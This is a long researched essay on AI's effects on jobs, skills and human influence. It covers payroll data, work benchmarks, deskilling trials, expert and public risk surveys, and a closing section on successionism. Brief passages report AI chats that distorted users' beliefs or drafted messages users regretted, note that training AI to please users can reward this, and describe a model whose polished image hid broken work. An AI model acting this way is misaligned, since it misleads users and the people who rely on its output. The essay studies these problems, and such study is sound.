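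Companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.6 million people a month, so this is roughly 1% of the total for those six months. The count is a poor measure of AI's effect. It may be too high because a company may prefer to blame AI when its real problem is weak sales, and too low because a company that uses software instead of replacing workers who leave has no layoffs to announce.

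Average hourly wages rose by 3.0% in the year to November 2026, the smallest increase in almost six years. Consumer prices were rising faster, at 3.8% in October, so wages were losing value. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' broader measure, which includes benefits, was still rising faster than inflation in the third quarter. Neither figure is specific to skilled work. In the payroll data, base salaries have hardly diverged between occupations more and less exposed to AI, or between young and older workers. This is weak reassurance, because base salaries leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, and employers rarely cut salaries even when they want fewer people.

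David Autor and Neil Thompson, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, argue that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks machines take over. If software does an accountant's data entry, the remaining work needs more expertise, so there may be fewer accountants on higher pay. If software makes the difficult judgements instead, more people can do the remaining work, and pay falls.

### Testing AI on paid work

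Job statistics show what employers have already done, but tests of AI on real work may give some idea of what they could do next. OpenAI's GDPval compares AI output with professionals' work on economically valuable tasks. In 2025, AI systems matched or beat the professionals nearly half the time.

The Remote Labor Index is harder because an AI has to complete a whole freelance project, such as making a new advertisement for a tree-care company or drawing a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The index contains 240 projects from 23 fields, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which developed it with the Center for AI Safety, says that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

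The best AI completed 2.5% of the projects when the index was launched in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% by July 2026. Better models account for only part of this rise. The testers also gave the newer systems better tools, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI to criticise drafts, and they allowed Fable 5 three times the usual budget. Projects that take people longer were not harder for the AI systems. They could finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

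In a test closer to an office job, Epoch AI gave AI systems tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

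### Why passing a test differs from replacing a worker

Test projects come with a clear brief and all the files, whereas employees spend much of the day finding out what the client wants, noticing that a file is missing, or deciding which project is worth doing. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but conclude that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

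Someone also has to check the work. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A client would have noticed only by opening the model. An AI judge used by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had accepted only 6.25%.

Failures also add to the cost of using AI. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt cost that much, one acceptable result would cost about $950, several times the median price of a project, not including the cost of paying someone to find it among the failures. Most attempts cost less than the limit, and prices may fall, but using AI that can sometimes do a job isn't necessarily cheaper than hiring a person.

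Even reliable AI does not necessarily reduce employment. Suppose a design studio needs 100 hours of human work a week, and AI halves the hours each order takes. If lower prices double the number of orders, the studio still needs 100 hours, but if orders rise by only a fifth, it needs 60.

The same example shows how AI can reduce employment without being able to do anybody's whole job. The studio that needs 60 hours can give the simpler tasks to AI, keep its experienced staff and not replace the next junior who leaves, without dismissing anyone. That would closely resemble the pattern in the payroll data.

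### An optimist and a pessimist look at the same figures

An optimist can reasonably say that AI has been used widely enough to judge its effect on jobs. Nearly half of American workers were using generative AI by 2025, and unemployment is still low. Job openings have reached almost 7.4 million, the most in over two years, and most of them are in white-collar sectors such as finance and insurance, according to Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026). Layoffs are at their lowest since mid-2024. The bank economist Bill Adams said this is not an "AI Jobspocalypse". Spending on AI is also creating jobs in factories and construction. On this view, young graduates are having a difficult few years, partly because of the pandemic, and will find other work as earlier generations did.

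A pessimist would reply that it is too early to judge, because the systems most people used in 2025 were much weaker than today's. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in nine months, and the shortfall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI kept growing long after interest rates peaked. The economist Samuel Tombs expects job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in early 2027, partly because companies are using AI for work that people used to do. Most worryingly, experienced workers may be safe only because they know things that nobody has written down, and they learned those things in the junior jobs that are now disappearing. In ten years, employers could be short of experienced people and have even more reason to buy machines.

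The optimist is right about the present. Employment has not fallen across most occupations, and the low labour share has causes that predate AI. But these figures are very weak evidence of where AI will lead. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise before they collapse, so both sides should expect a healthy job market at this stage. The pessimist also cannot treat the shortfall among young workers as the start of a general decline, because earlier technologies hurt particular groups without making human work unnecessary.

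A similar shortfall among workers in their forties would be stronger evidence, especially if employers were dismissing them and they could not find comparable work. If output per hour surged while total hours fell, that would also be hard to explain as a slump in graduate hiring.

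## Whether people who rely on AI lose skill and judgement

If AI takes over the junior jobs in which people learn a trade, there may one day be too few experienced people left. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell fears that a whole civilisation could lose its skills in a similar way, which he calls enfeeblement. People have kept civilisation going by teaching what they know to each new generation, which Russell estimates has taken about a trillion person-years so far. They had no alternative, because a book on bridge-building is useless until somebody understands it. Once machines can understand and apply such knowledge, people will no longer have to, and they could become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

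Enfeeblement matters mainly to the claim that people will lose their influence. People can take back decisions they have handed to machines only if somebody still knows how to make those decisions. But many lost skills don't matter. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. By its definition, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge things by their own values or to act on those values.

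### Losing the ability to care

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that knowledge is not the most important thing people could lose. Rousse is more worried about their capacity to care, meaning to find that some things matter and to act accordingly. The paper treats caring as a set of skills rather than a feeling:

- being drawn to something before working out what use it is, as people are when they fall in love;
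- turning a vague unease into words that other people can act on;
- committing to a person or project without a guarantee that it will work out;
- making requests and promises, and holding one another to them.

The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women recognise a common kind of mistreatment at work and organise against it. Rousse fears that people will get less practice at finding words for such experiences if AI drafts their messages and arguments for them. An AI that always recommends the best option could also leave them less able to take a risk on something they believe in.

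This would be a loss of influence even if every technical skill survived, because people who do not care how things turn out have no reason to use their skills. But Rousse presents no data and assumes that caring fades without practice. Convenience can also help people to care, since someone who lets software arrange her meetings may have more time for her friends.

### Doctors who got used to AI

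Researchers can measure technical skill more easily. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen, and across 44 randomised trials they raised this detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.

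Four Polish centres introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of how 19 doctors there performed without it. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations.

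The doctors may have come to rely on the machine to direct their attention. In an earlier experiment, people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking it. But the Polish study did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else could have changed between the two periods. Zhou points out that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The later group contained more men, who have adenomas more often, which makes the result more striking. However, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before.

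*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

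| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had AI. But they were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to allow a true fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

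Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other examinations, and that the effect may wear off once they stop using it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, makes this explanation less convincing. It covers three years at a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. So far, the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is mainly one before-and-after comparison, which two larger studies do not support.

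### Students and programmers who learn with AI

The evidence is stronger for people who have not learned the skill yet. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues report an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints rather than answers, and some with only their textbooks and notes. Compared with the textbook group, students scored 48% higher during practice with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hint-giving one. When all the students then worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The hint-giving version largely prevented this harm.

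Much shorter use can also hurt unaided performance. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that disappeared without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who lost the assistant solved 57% of those problems, while people who never had it solved 74%. Those who lost it also skipped nearly twice as many.

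That experiment had a flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not those who had got their answers from the AI. In a second experiment with 585 people, they tested everybody beforehand instead. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Results varied a lot with how people said they had used the assistant:

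| Use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Solved without AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% |

People who had the assistant but ignored it did better than the control group. The assistant can hardly have helped them, so they were probably more motivated or more able, even though the groups had scored about the same beforehand. Those who asked for answers may have been less motivated or less able. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right, and an employee or a student before an exam might try harder. Most importantly, the control group had just worked through eleven problems while many of the others had copied the answers, so the result looks more like missed practice than the loss of an ability people already had.

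Missed practice adds up if it continues for years. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of records from an online learning platform, covering almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems they could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them.

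AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 63.5% and the others scored 56.3%. A week later the scores were 53.9% and 50.0%. The AI group also wrote better essays in the second session, when nobody had AI.

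How these students used their time may explain some of the difference from the other experiments. Those with AI took as long on average as those without, but spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching. Most of them asked the chatbot to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but this advantage was gone a week later.

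Other recent results fall in between. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students in a course on mathematical proofs who had earlier access to AI got higher homework marks but did no better in the exam. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm when adults lost access to an AI assistant after a work task, and found that less educated participants kept a small part of their gains.

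Programmers' skills matter especially here, because somebody has to check the code that AI writes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half with AI assistance and half without. The AI group scored 17% lower on a later quiz and was not significantly faster on average. They had more trouble understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors in it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that those who engaged with the AI's explanations lost less than those who handed over the work.

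*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, found a similar split. Among ordinary users, those whose pattern of practice suggested that AI was doing the work improved more slowly, but this was not true among users who had qualified for elite contests. Experience also seems to help lawyers. In an experiment cited by Contractor and Reyes, using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones.

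In most of these studies people chose how to use AI, so weak or unmotivated learners may have been more likely to ask for answers. The Turkish experiment is more convincing because the researchers decided which students got hints. It suggests the harm depends on how companies design AI and how schools use it, and is therefore avoidable. But a hint takes more effort to use than an answer, and 61% of the AI users in the second fractions experiment mainly wanted answers.

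### Do people still add anything to AI?

Losing a skill matters less if people who have it no longer improve the result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, the figures in the same order were 81%, 73% and 90%.

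The arithmetic is simple when a person has the final say:

team's accuracy = AI's accuracy + errors the person corrects − right answers the person spoils

Suppose an AI gets 90 cases out of 100 right, and a doctor overrules it in 15. If she corrects five errors but changes ten right answers to wrong ones, the team gets 85 right. To improve on the AI's results, she has to be right more often than it is in the cases where she overrules it, though she need not be better overall. This gets harder as the AI's errors become rarer.

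People can also make too little use of AI by ignoring its good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, tested 50 doctors on written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, then a leading language model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only the usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%.

AI has since outperformed doctors working alone by a wide margin in more realistic tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and general physicians asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The study tested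 AI and physicians separately, but with a gap that large, a physician who often overruled the system would probably make its diagnoses worse.

This supports the claim that the economy could do without human work, at least for diagnosis from information that a computer can handle. Treating patients also involves examining them, winning their trust and finding out which risks they would rather take. A society might want to keep doctors who can diagnose even if they ordinarily add nothing, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the system had started to fail. The results from programmers are worrying here, since finding errors was one of the skills people learned less well with AI.

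### What people hand over in conversation

Skill at fractions or diagnosis is different from judgement about one's own life. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower the user:

- reality distortion, in which the user comes to believe something false;
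- value judgement distortion, in which the user leaves moral judgements to the AI;
- action distortion, in which the user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI, and these may not reflect the user's values.

The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values. An AI model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild reality distortion, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe.

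Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. When moderate cases are included, the combined rate for all three kinds was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in those on software development.

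The study also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% a user had acted in a way that did not reflect their values. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This is close to what Rousse fears, though it is rare. The true rates are probably higher, since many people would never return to the conversation to express regret.

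In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users had actually come to believe something false, but below average when they had acted against their values. This is probably because people who acted against their values often knew that something had gone wrong. A company that trained its AI simply to please users could therefore make it more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage such behaviour.

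These conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why. AI might have changed, or different people might have been giving feedback. The severity ratings are also rough. The classifier was within one level of a human's judgement more than 95% of the time, but that is not a very demanding test on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues expect teams of people and AI assistants to outcompete people working alone, and they use this to connect these individual cases to gradual disempowerment. Small distortions could also build up over a lifetime, as each decision leaves a person in a situation that suits their values a little less. The data offer only limited support for this connection. Disempowering conversations were most common in people's private lives. They were rare in software development, which made up about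 40% of use and is much closer to the kind of work the argument is about.

### From individuals to a civilisation

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how individuals' loss of skill and judgement might spread to a whole society. Each decision to delegate a task to AI is sensible by itself, but it makes the next unaided attempt a little harder, so people delegate more. They may eventually lose the ability to recognise bad advice. Competition also pushes organisations to automate decisions about loans, hiring and medical care, and they lose the staff who could have questioned those decisions. After a certain point, reversing these changes becomes practically impossible.

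None of the experiments tests that whole sequence. Only some people need to keep a given skill, and most already have no idea how to run a power station. But a civilisation needs enough people who have the skill, and institutions that keep training them even when machines do the daily work. In 2013, for example, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that constant use of automatic systems was weakening their ability to recover from an emergency. Experiments on individuals cannot show whether governments and companies would keep paying for such practice for decades, especially if competitors had stopped.

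Short trials could also miss a slow decline. If, hypothetically, each generation of engineers learned 95% of what the previous one knew, few studies would be large enough to detect the difference, but after ten generations only about 60% of the original knowledge would remain. People who noticed the decline could stop it by changing how they teach, perhaps with AI tutors that give hints. Chat records are even less suited to measuring such a change. *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations one at a time and did not follow anybody from one month to the next.

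The most important group to study is people who have had capable AI since their first day at school, but they are still too young to be doctors or engineers. Researchers therefore cannot yet find out whether they could take over if the AI failed. The doctors in Poland and the experienced doctors in Norway learned their trade before they used AI, as did nearly everyone who now supervises it.

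## What experts and the public expect

No economy yet exists in which machines can do every job, so researchers ask people what they expect. The answers are weak evidence about how soon machines could do all human work and whether people might lose control of them. They are better evidence of how people feel about AI now, and therefore of how much resistance it may meet.

### When machines could do all human work

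In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The table gives the years by which researchers saw a 50% chance of each, along with the results of two earlier surveys.

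| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the forecast date for automating every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that the people asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may make full automation seem further away.

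The forecasts also depended on the format of the question. Researchers who named the year in which the chance of machines that can do every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away. The answers of those who instead gave the chance for particular years put it 34 years away.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but has not published the results. The closest recent comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a top professional, for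 at most five times the cost.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. The experts' date is slightly later than the one researchers gave for all tasks in the 2023 survey, even though this AGI should arrive earlier than the machines in that survey, because it would not have to do physical work or be cheaper than people. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus moved their forecast earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

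Questions about what a panel will agree on can also mislead readers. The Forecasting Research Institute earlier asked how panellists would later describe AI progress, and reported the answers as if they were probabilities. But someone could be 90% sure that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to its *Introducing LEAP*.

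### Why economists still expect people to work

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. In one scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists expected that in this scenario 55% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now. Experts across the groups attributed about half of that fall to AI, or about 10 million jobs.

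Forecasters disagreed considerably about the share of adults who will be in the labour force. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives a range from 45.5% at the 10th percentile to 61% at the 90th, so even at the low end nearly half of adults would be in the labour force.

This does not mean that economists think the economy will still need human work, since people in Restrepo's model can keep jobs that add almost nothing to output. The measure also includes people who are looking for work, so it could stay steady even if unemployment rose sharply.

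Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed more with one another than with the other groups. Most of the disagreement about the long run concerned how very capable AI would affect the economy, not how soon it would arrive. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore leave much of this disagreement unresolved.

### Extinction and loss of control

Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. A different group of respondents estimated the probability of the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second median should have been lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome.

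Between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought that machines able to do every task were more likely to turn out well than badly, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome that bad.

The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, but sees some evidence that it is a small part.

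Only 15% of the invited researchers took part, and critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to do so. Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but people who have barely considered a question may say 5% when they just mean "unlikely".

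An experiment that Karger and others published in 2023 suggests how much the way a question is asked could matter. College graduates put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave a median answer of about 1 in 15 million when asked to use the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers are as easily swayed, because those who had thought most about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest.

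Estimates also depend on who answers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting on existential risks. A commenter points out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used the 2023 question but told respondents to assume that AI companies would be largely unimpeded.

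| Respondents | Outcome caused by AI | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 (any cause) | 25% |
| 89 people before the Harvard talk, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60% |

After about an hour of talk and discussion, a third of the Harvard audience raised their estimates, and the median moved into the 60–80% band. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Soares, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave the talk, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with him.

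In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The experts also considered whether people might lose political influence, and they see a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid.

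### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities, because a number hides how uncertain the researchers are. In mid-2024 they instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named an existential risk. About 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation, 7% the effect on jobs, and 4% alignment and control.

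O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention extinction receives, but it is compatible with Grace's 5%. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan's sample of 4,260 is larger than Grace's but represents only about 4% of the people invited.

*Being Human in 2035* (2025), published by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, collects nearly 200 essays by technology experts on how AI might change people. Many contributors feared that people would think less deeply and trust their own abilities less, while some expected more curiosity and creativity. The essays are useful for their arguments, but the contributors were not a random sample, so counting their opinions would not show what experts in general believe.

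### Experts and the public

AI researchers are much more hopeful than the public. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public. More than a third of the British respondents, but fewer than 1% of researchers, did not think AI could improve people's lives at all. The two groups largely agreed about harms, though, and most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

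American opinion of AI is negative and fairly stable. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The figures were almost the same a year earlier.

Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% held this view, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a similar 63% for "too quickly", but only 19% for "about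 right" and 2% for "too slowly". Pew also recorded 16% as "not sure", which may explain much of the difference.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that few people want to stop AI completely, partly because they want the United States to stay ahead of China and hope for medical breakthroughs. But in August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). Some of them may not expect this to happen, since someone who gives permanent mass unemployment a one in ten chance could reasonably say they are concerned.

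The Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to experts and the public:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Median chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

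Experts expect more good from AI than the public does, but they also think a disaster is more likely. The public seems to expect AI to matter less overall. On a ten-point scale of technologies' importance, the public's average forecast for AI in 2040 was 7.25, while the experts' was 8.06.

### Differences between countries

Pew's survey of 25 countries in spring 2025 found that about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% in South Korea. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

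Ipsos polls people online, and its samples in countries such as China and Indonesia are more urban, educated and well-off than the population. If such people like AI more than others do, the polls make the gap look larger than it is. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since South Koreans are about as likely to be online as Americans.

Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to surpass people sooner than those who studied in North America did, and Grace reports that they also gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Public enthusiasm for AI in Asia therefore doesn't mean that the region's experts think it is safe.

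### Forecasts that can be checked

Some forecasts of AI's abilities have already proved too cautious. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI was to help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and a quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* The researchers in the 2023 survey had expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing mathematical problem.

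Forecasts for the near future have done better. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the typical forecaster in an exercise covering 2025 was about right on AI test scores but underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention. Predicting whether people will lose their influence is much harder than predicting next year's test scores. Such forecasts have no track record, and nobody could check a correct forecast of human extinction.

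AI company staff may know about unpublished results, but they also have a financial interest in people believing the technology is powerful. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Either better information or self-interest could explain the difference. Self-interest could also lead staff to play down dangers, so it is hard to know which way to correct their answers. Twenty of the 25 still named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

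### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and poor treatment of workers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits.

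The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that individuals do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. But governments and newspapers have limited time and money, and reading a few headlines differs from seeing years of coverage, so the experiments do not settle whether warnings about extinction draw political attention away from other problems.

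## Whether it would be bad for humanity to be replaced

Most surveys of AI risk count human extinction among the worst possible outcomes. But a minority of AI researchers, philosophers and technologists think AI replacing humanity could be a good outcome, which people should allow or even seek. This view is called successionism. The dispute is about what would be lost if humanity were replaced, not how likely that is.

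### The case for a successor

Hans Moravec, the roboticist who expected machines to price people out of land and energy, was cheerful about the prospect. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec concludes that the human race is in its last century and suggests how to help the process along. He called the machines "the children of our minds" and titled a 1988 book *Mind Children*. He thought people should welcome machines in the same spirit as parents who hope their children will outlive them and do better than they did.

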